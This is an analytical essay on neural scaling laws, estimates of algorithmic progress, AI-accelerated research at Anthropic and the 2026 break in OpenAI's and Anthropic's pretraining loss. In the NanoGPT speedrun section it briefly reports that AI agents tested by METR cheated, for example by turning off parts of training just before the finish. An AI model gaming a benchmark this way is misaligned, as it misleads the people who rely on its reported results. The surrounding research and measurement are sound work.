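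The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the features that matter for the prediction can vary, rather than the number of words in a passage. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the distances between neighboring points inside trained networks. The formula worked well when they trained small networks to imitate another network with 2 to 19 inputs, and it also fitted a simple image classifier.

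The theory worked less well for language. The 2020 study's model-size exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but measurements inside GPT-2 gave more than 90. With 90 dimensions, the formula would predict an exponent of 0.044, so language models improve considerably faster with size than the theory predicts. Sharma and Kaplan could not say whether the mismatch came from the transformer, the structure of language or an oversimplification in the theory.

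They had expected some such cases, because 4/d is only a minimum for the rate of improvement. In one experiment, a function of nine inputs was the sum of three functions of three inputs each. The networks learned the parts separately, and their loss fell as if the problem had three dimensions. *Precision Machine Learning* (2022) also treats 4/d as a lower bound and looks for ways to exceed it.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) also traces exponents to intrinsic dimension, in the range where most real networks operate. That dimension depends partly on how the network represents the data, so the data alone doesn't fix the slope, and a design that finds a simpler representation should have a steeper one. The paper suggests that automated searches for better designs could target the exponent. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory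 for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) applies the idea to transformers and derives an exponent of 2/d for model size, where d is the intrinsic dimension, so even the numerator depends on the assumptions.

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studies a toy learner and finds that many, but not all, data distributions lead to power laws. In its main example, a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words, and the exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. However, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov obtained scaling laws from random walks on networks of points, even though the data had no power-law structure. They also trained transformers on simplified versions of language and saw the exponents change steadily as the language became simpler. The data clearly affect the exponent, but researchers have not agreed on which property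 matters.

### Limits that bind every method

Statisticians can prove some limits that apply even to methods nobody has invented. Charles Stone published a classic example in 1982. Suppose a learner sees n random, noisy examples of an unknown function with d inputs, and knows only that the function is smooth. Smoothness is a number s, roughly how many times one can differentiate the function. No method can guarantee that its average squared error will fall faster than

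n^(−2s/(2s + d))

With s = 2, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data when d = 2 and nearly 12,000 times as much when d = 50. Better hardware or a better-designed network cannot improve on this guarantee. A similar theorem for language would counter the argument that we can learn nothing about unknown methods by studying known ones.

But the theorem covers a class of problems, and the rate it gives depends heavily on the class. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) mentions a class in which the error falls as 1/n, far faster than in Stone's fifty-dimensional example. Nobody knows which class describes language. The guarantee also has to cover the hardest function in the class, while a language model has to learn only human language, which may be much easier, for instance because grammar lets a learner apply one rule to millions of sentences.

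Measurements of dimension don't resolve this. Sharma and Kaplan found more than 90 dimensions when they compared separate passages but only about 7 within a single passage, and concluded that one number may not be enough to describe text. Stone's formula gives very different limits for 7 and 90 dimensions.

Another weakness is the assumption that training examples are random. The perceptron's error falls as 1/n with n random examples but exponentially with well-chosen ones, so a limit for random examples does not apply to well-chosen ones. Language model developers already depart from a random sample of the web when they filter text, rewrite it and use programs to check a model's answers.

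Finally, a learner that starts with correct assumptions faces a smaller class of problems and needs less data. Evolution may have given children assumptions that help them learn to speak. An engineer who found equally useful assumptions could build them into a network without violating any theorem. Proving this impossible would require a description of language precise enough to show what every learner must still learn from data, and no such description exists.

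## How much progress comes from better methods rather than more compute

A shortage of compute would slow AI less if better methods could replace larger training runs. How much they can replace depends partly on how much better methods contributed to past progress and partly on whether those methods needed large runs to work.

### Measuring methods in units of compute

Researchers usually measure improvement in methods by how much less compute a new method needs than an older one to reach the same result. The most direct way is to retrain old and new systems and compare them. According to Ho and colleagues, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match the leading system of 2012.

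The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the target accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated how long it took for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy to halve. The halving time was 7.7 months for labeling 60 percent of images correctly, but only about three weeks for 88 percent, which was close to the best result at the time. They preferred to measure progress by fitting one formula to many systems at once.

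Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more as time passed:

L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. For example, if parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

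They fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using published and new scores on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, halving every 14 months cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 200, and halving every 5 months cuts it by a factor of about 3 million. The often-quoted factor of 22,000 falls between these, but no comparison within the data shows a saving as large as 10,000-fold.

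Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed a little under two thirds of the total, and better methods contributed the rest. In a second calculation, based on how much each factor lowered perplexity, compute accounted for an estimated 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. The share depends on which models one compares. Methods account for about 41 percent of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but about 5 percent of the improvement from a transformer of 2018 to GPT-2, released a year later.

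Most of the progress from better methods came from better use of data rather than of parameters. The formula counts both networks that learn more from each token and training sets with better text as the same kind of progress, so this progress may not help a developer who is short of text. For example, filtering out bad web pages counts as progress in methods, though it leaves fewer tokens to train on. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods in image recognition helped systems short of compute more than systems short of data.

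Better methods and larger training runs also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate with any statistical fit. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress from better methods about tenfold.

These estimates cover only pretraining. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, though these models cost considerably more to run.

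### Gains that grow with compute

To account for the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the method of tracking word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining results from separate papers can greatly overstate progress.

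They took estimates for three further improvements from other studies:

- about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only part of the network
- up to 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better tokenizers

Multiplied together, all of this comes to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. They measured a gap between LSTMs and transformers that widened with compute, and extrapolated it to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They also calculated the benefit of dividing compute between model size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020.

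| Change | Compute saved at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two rows list scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with training compute. Together they make up 88 percent of the gain. But 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers or many small innovations could fill the gap.

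The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate extends the curves to about 100,000 times that compute, so small errors in the exponents would change it a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

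Ho and colleagues had put the transformer's advantage at only about 7-fold, with an interval of 3 to 46. The two estimates differ largely because of their assumptions. In the formula behind the smaller estimate, the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so its advantage hardly changes with scale. If the advantage grew with scale, the extra gain would appear in that formula as progress over time, as if researchers had kept inventing better methods.

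A single invention whose benefit grew with compute could explain why progress in methods looked so steady. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so such an invention would have produced a smooth yearly gain long after its discovery. The calculated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

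At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. A university laboratory with a small budget would have seen much slower progress than OpenAI did.

### A worked example

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to show how a method whose efficiency advantage grows with scale can distort forecasts. In its example, a mixture-of-experts network is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

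If the advantage grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.3. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the new method would need about 1.5 times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher would reject it. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a slightly better learning rate could hide its advantage.

Suppose a company discovers the method when its training runs use 10²⁰ FLOP and later scales them up to 10²⁵. It would then record a fourfold improvement in methods. If its runs had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the improvement would have been only 1.1-fold.

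Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, is interested in whether AI could bring about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Many models of this process depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Forecasters estimate r from years when compute was growing quickly. If part of the measured efficiency gains came from that growth, the estimate is too high for a period when compute isn't growing.

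Davidson accepts this but expects the error to be small, because companies probably compare each model with its predecessor. In another made-up case, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

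The difference is modest for one year but grows over time. Over five years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain compounds to about 410-fold, and a 2.5-fold yearly gain to about 98-fold. Gundlach and colleagues add that scarce compute would make new methods harder to discover, since researchers could not run the large experiments that reveal them. Davidson's correction does not include this effect. AI companies could measure the effect it does include by retraining models with old and new methods at the same scale, and Davidson urges them to publish the results.

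### Many small improvements

Because most refinements in the experiments saved so little, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs. But the NanoGPT speedrun is a reason to take refinements more seriously. In this public contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same hardware, and each record builds on earlier ones. They made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, although the average step increased the speed by only about 4 percent.

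Each record is the time taken by the complete recipe, so the 33-fold gain already accounts for overlap between improvements. But the contest rewards code that runs faster on the chips as well as methods that need less arithmetic. All the records are for one small model, and some of the tricks may not help a large one.

METR (2026) used the speedrun to study whether AI agents can do this kind of research. It measured the agents' "expenditure horizon," roughly the spending level above which people make progress more cheaply than the agents. The Decoder reports that the best horizons were a few thousand dollars, while the human work behind the records was worth an estimated $250,000. One reviewer admired a low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 but thought most of the agents' other changes only adjusted settings. The agents cheated several times, for instance by turning off parts of training just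 before the finish. METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so newer agents may do better.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic gave evidence that better methods can substitute for larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that outsiders overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the company used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable available, and that some took much less. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

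Kaplan, whose post made the same disclosure, attributed it to very fast algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan believes that better methods now account for most of the growth in models' ability, so pretraining loss is a much better guide to a model's ability than training compute is. Kaplan also thinks that a developer moving as fast as it could might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

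*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish said the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have exceeded the figure. These are among Anthropic's strongest models, so the disclosure does not show that the company's best results came from small runs.

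Knowing that Anthropic's training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP also doesn't show how fast their compute grew. It could have grown several-fold a year within that limit, and methods whose benefits increase with scale would then still have become more valuable. Outsiders would need to know the compute used for each successive model to test whether progress depends on growing compute.

A company can still need many chips even if its final training run is smaller. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company may try hundreds of ideas to find the few that make its final run efficient, and the compute total for that run leaves out the failed experiments. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress in methods even if every company still had enough chips for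 its final training runs.

The disclosure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. McCandlish said this threshold could miss capable models, and Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. Better methods would eventually let developers train capable models with less than 10²⁵ FLOP too.

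### How much AI speeds up its own development

In a study of Anthropic published on November 5, 2026, METR examined whether AI was making research faster. METR staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29. They reviewed employee surveys, scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute and efficiency, and conducted about 15 interviews.

METR found that Anthropic's score on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR also judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, though training compute may still have been growing.

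Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. The percentage applies only to the speedup, not to all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. That is a little under two fifths of Anthropic's present pace, and without AI the company would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

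The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had reasoned that diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute made a large acceleration unlikely unless some other input grew a lot. AI labor appears to be that input. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people, which fits the speedrun results, where older agents working alone added little. They also saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

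Employees gave much higher estimates of the benefit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

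Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR says much of the redacted evidence supports several interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

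The main rival explanation, which nostalgebraist suggests, is that Anthropic was getting the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got in 2024. The change is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without any internal models, nostalgebraist points out, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. METR partly allows for this explanation, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could then have sustained it.

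Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and little other change in the pace. Adding the recent internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published.

METR lists further reasons why it may have overestimated the speedup. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison. METR may also have underestimated the speedup, because some growth rates had recently risen again and AI was taking over more research tasks. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged in a separate review that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration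 at the time.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months and found no evidence of a major bottleneck in methods, data, training compute or compute for experiments. But its view had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

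## A measured break in a trend: pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's measure of ability at Anthropic mixes the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining loss reflects only pretraining, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026. OpenAI's loss had barely moved for almost three years and then dropped sharply within nine months. The figures therefore show how well a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have predicted later losses by extending the old trend.

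### What a scaling law predicts

Suppose the distance between the loss L and its floor E falls as a power γ of training compute C:

L − E = kC^(−γ)

Suppose also that compute grows at a steady rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor (1.39 for fourfold growth). After t years compute has risen from C₀ to C₀e^(gt), so

L − E = kC₀^(−γ) · e^(−γgt)

The distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. Differentiating gives the speed at which the loss falls:

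yearly fall in loss = γg(L − E)

Since γ and g are constant while L − E keeps shrinking, the loss falls by less each year. With refitted constants, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a γ of about 0.18. If compute grows fourfold each year, a loss that starts 0.40 above its floor would fall by about 0.09 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the third.

The same equation covers better methods if g is the growth of effective compute. Under this law, loss can start falling faster only if effective compute starts growing faster or a new method has a larger exponent.

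### OpenAI's figures

GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99 in 2022, and GPT-4 had about 0.91 in March 2023. Later models improved little on GPT-4, except for GPT-4.5, an unusually large model with a loss of 0.876. GPT-4o was at 0.904 in 2024 and o3 at 0.902 in April 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, still differed little from it.

The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, put the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model in the same range as Microsoft's own 0.819. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and 机器之心 gives 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released.

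Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two connected straight lines to these figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain (机器之心 gives a range of about 4 to 10), and the second line covers only nine months of models. But the unreleased model has a lower loss than any model used in the fit.

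Extending the first line from February would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 by November. The second line falls by about 0.12 over those months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

A forecaster who used the scaling law instead of a straight line could have done even worse. Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the curve then flattened, as the equation predicts for a loss close to its floor. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 took about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. With a γ of 0.18, that should have removed 39 percent of the distance to the floor. The loss fell by only 0.034, which implies that GPT-4 was about 0.09 above a floor of about 0.82. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is well below that floor.

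No method can get below the true irreducible loss, so this estimate of it would have been wrong. The estimate assumes that an exponent measured on web text also holds for OpenAI's code, and small errors in the losses change the result a lot. If GPT-4's loss had been 0.95 instead of 0.91, the same calculation would have put the irreducible loss at 0.76. Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss, so a flat stretch in the curve is weak evidence that a model is near it.

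### Which period was unusual

The equation can also be solved for the growth in effective compute that would explain the observed fall. The table gives this growth for three possible floors, again with a γ of 0.18, assuming a typical loss of 0.90 for the slow period and 0.82 for the fast one.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute, 2022–2025 | Yearly growth after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
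| 0.20 | 1.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.4-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.6-fold | 160-fold |

For comparison, training compute at the industry's frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues found that better methods made the same compute roughly three times as effective each year. Together these would make effective compute grow 11- to 14-fold a year. Growth in OpenAI's slow period was far below this rate on any of the three floors. Growth in the fast period may have been close to it, if the floor is a little below 0.50.

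So the years of slow progress may need more explaining than the fast year. Halving the exponent γ would square every figure in the table, but growth over the slow period would still be less than threefold, which supports the same conclusion. The figures for 2026 are much less certain, because a smaller exponent or a high floor would imply growth in compute or a jump in methods far beyond anything in the historical record.

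Reports from the time help explain the flat years. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which the leading companies had released strong small models but no large ones that were much better than their predecessors. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, reportedly improved on it by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

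The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic. It said the company had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and the model had improved as scaling would predict, but Anthropic had used it to generate training data and grade answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. If a company doesn't release its largest models, the performance of its released models can look flat even when pretraining is working well.

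The title of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is therefore right about the end of OpenAI's curve, but the middle of the curve looks very much like a plateau. The figures show that this plateau was temporary, but not whether OpenAI could have avoided it by training a bigger model sooner.

### Anthropic's figures

Twelve days after OpenAI, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心 lists these values:

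| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
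| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Because the two companies used different test text, only the shapes of their curves are worth comparing.

Anthropic's curve also gets steeper in 2026, but by much less. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. This comparison overstates the recent speedup, because it ends with an internal model while the earlier points are released models. Among released models alone, the loss has fallen by only 0.013 since April, which is at most about one and a half times the earlier rate. Across the three internal models, the loss fell by 0.013 in three months, but three points are weak evidence of a trend.

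Proportional changes make the two curves a little easier to compare. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7 percent a year before April and has fallen by roughly 17 percent a year since. OpenAI's fell by only about 2 percent a year before February and has fallen by about 19 percent a year since. If these percentages can be compared across two sets of test text, the companies have recently been improving at similar rates, and OpenAI's break looks larger mainly because its earlier progress was so slow.

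### A backlog of research and compute

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared in about March 2026, at about the time of the bend in METR's chart. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Its supply of computing power kept growing, so once it solved the problems it could make its training runs much larger in quick succession.

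Five or six months passed between Spud and what gw believes was the base model for GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months, so there was enough time for a second large run, and perhaps for several that overlapped. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but criticizes METR for omitting the possibility from its report.

In a footnote to OpenAI's post, Pachocki largely agrees with gw. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model in the same series, likewise says the model brings together "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. A product announcement is weak evidence by itself, and OpenAI has reasons to credit its success to patient investment. But Pachocki was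 also warning about AI that speeds up its own development, so he had little reason to play down the role of automation.

Only the backlog explanation implies that the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its delayed ideas and spare compute. In that case, the average fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 0.06 a year, would be a better guide to the future than either of METR's two rates.

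This explanation fits Anthropic's curve less well. Nobody has described a similar two-year failure there, although the unchanged loss of the three Sonnet models is consistent with one. Anthropic also trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so very large training runs are unlikely to be the main reason for its lower loss.

### A new method

OpenAI may also have found a substantially better way to pretrain models. A chart of loss against time can't show whether such a method improved the scaling law's constant or its exponent, because several one-time improvements, each in a different model, look like a steeper slope.

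The published losses rule out one simple version of this idea, in which the loss drops sharply once and then resumes its old slow decline. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, and the loss then fell further with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. That pattern fits a series of refinements, a series of larger runs, or a new method that OpenAI scaled up gradually.

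Microsoft's MAI-2 Base reached 0.819 on the same test, far below the level at which OpenAI had been stuck until the end of 2025. This is a small piece of evidence that OpenAI's improvement did not come from a secret only it knows. However, Microsoft is an unusually close partner of OpenAI, and its access to the test set shows that the two companies share some internal material.

The missing compute figures are needed to tell whether this was a paradigm shift. Extrapolating loss over time failed. But if OpenAI's compute jumped in 2026, a scaling law relating loss to compute could still have held, and the forecaster's mistake would have been to assume that compute would keep growing at a steady rate.

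### Help from AI

METR found that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This doesn't contradict Pachocki's footnote, because METR was explaining a rise in ability at Anthropic, while the footnote is about the fall in OpenAI's loss.

AI help is a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's break. If large runs take three or four months, a model released in March 2026 must have begun training by late 2025, and OpenAI's researchers must have developed the methods before that, with weaker AI assistants. Pachocki says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, so AI help could be sustaining a fall in loss that began for other reasons. If so, the loss should keep falling quickly after any backlog is gone.

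### A measurement artifact

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the choice of test. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did. Their loss on code could therefore fall quickly even if they were improving more slowly at predicting other text. Pachocki concedes that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of the much older GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on.

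In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested the objection on models whose weights anyone can download. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and loss predicted ability about equally well whichever kind he used.

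This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Each of Ivanov's three mixtures combined three datasets. Single datasets agreed with one another less closely, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset, from one company's code. The open models also don't show how much OpenAI changed its own training mixture.

The tokenizer is another possible source of distortion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and its chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens. Each one carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good at predicting the text as a whole. Suleyman suggests that companies avoid the problem by reporting bits per byte:

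bits per byte = (loss ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

If the new tokenizer needed 4 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.95 instead of 0.91. The switch could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the slow period look slower than it was. It can't explain the drop two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

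OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. But it tests every model on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects all of them, and much of the error cancels in a comparison between two models. Random error would also be unlikely to make one model after another look better.

The loss can also depend on details of training that have little to do with a model's usefulness. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer facing a limit on loss could make its figure look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Nobody had a reason to do this before companies proposed such limits, but ordinary changes in training methods could have affected earlier figures in similar ways. Future figures will be harder to trust if regulators or companies use them to limit the pace of AI development.

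Anthropic's curve is the best evidence that the change is real, because a different company measured its own models and also found a faster decline in 2026. The curve doesn't confirm a speedup as large as sevenfold, however. According to 机器之心, METR also found no equally large acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores. But RL had kept those scores rising while the loss was flat, so one would expect them to speed up less than the loss. In Ivanov's data, models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index as post-training improved, about half the overall pace of the best open models.

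The break probably has several of these causes, with the backlog the largest at OpenAI and artifacts somewhat distorting the break's exact size. Artifacts alone are a less likely explanation because the change appeared at two companies. AI help is also less likely because it would have to have started earlier than Pachocki describes.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is the compute used to pretrain each model, which would let readers plot loss against compute instead of dates. OpenAI mostly added compute if the 2026 models lie on the line through the earlier ones, and its methods improved if they lie below it.

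OpenAI could train small models at several scales with its 2024 and 2026 recipes to learn whether a better method changed the constant or the exponent. These tests would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

The artifact explanation would be the easiest to check. OpenAI still has its old base models and could score them all, in bits per byte, on new web text, books and code from other organizations. A bend that appears only on OpenAI's code would support Ord. Training start dates would also help, because OpenAI's chart mixes evaluation dates with release dates, which include delays for testing and product decisions.

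Separating human from AI contributions would be much harder. A company could retrain a model without the changes that AI systems proposed, but this would not account for the time that AI saved engineers on their own ideas.

### An avalanche in 2027

Pachocki thinks that AI could speed up pretraining research far more than it has so far. He writes that OpenAI could conceivably see many fundamental advances in quick succession "as soon as 2027." He bases this on the company's experience in mathematics. For more than a year, researchers had been testing their models on open problems. After they upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, they saw one solution after another appear in a single Slack thread, answering questions that some of them had thought about for years.

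Deep learning might be ready for something similar, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. For example, Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay was about 30 times too weak when text is scarce, which anyone with a modest cluster could have discovered earlier. There may also be a feedback loop. In the discussion that Mowshowitz quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI says that clever ideas lower the loss, and that models with a lower loss are better at producing them.

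The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, which Pachocki partly acknowledges when he says that deep learning relies more on experiments. A computer can check a finished proof quickly and with near certainty, but a new training method may look worse than the old one in a small test and prove better only in a large one, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. Even if an AI system produced a thousand good ideas in a week, testing them would be delayed until chips were available. Many ideas whose benefits show up at small scale could arrive in quick succession, while those that need large runs would come much more slowly.

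"Conceivably" is also cautious, and Pachocki gives no probability. In a related forecast that is easier to test, he expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027 at METR's recent rate, around mid-2027 at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and in spring 2028 at the rate of the slow years. With an avalanche, OpenAI would reach it before any of these dates.

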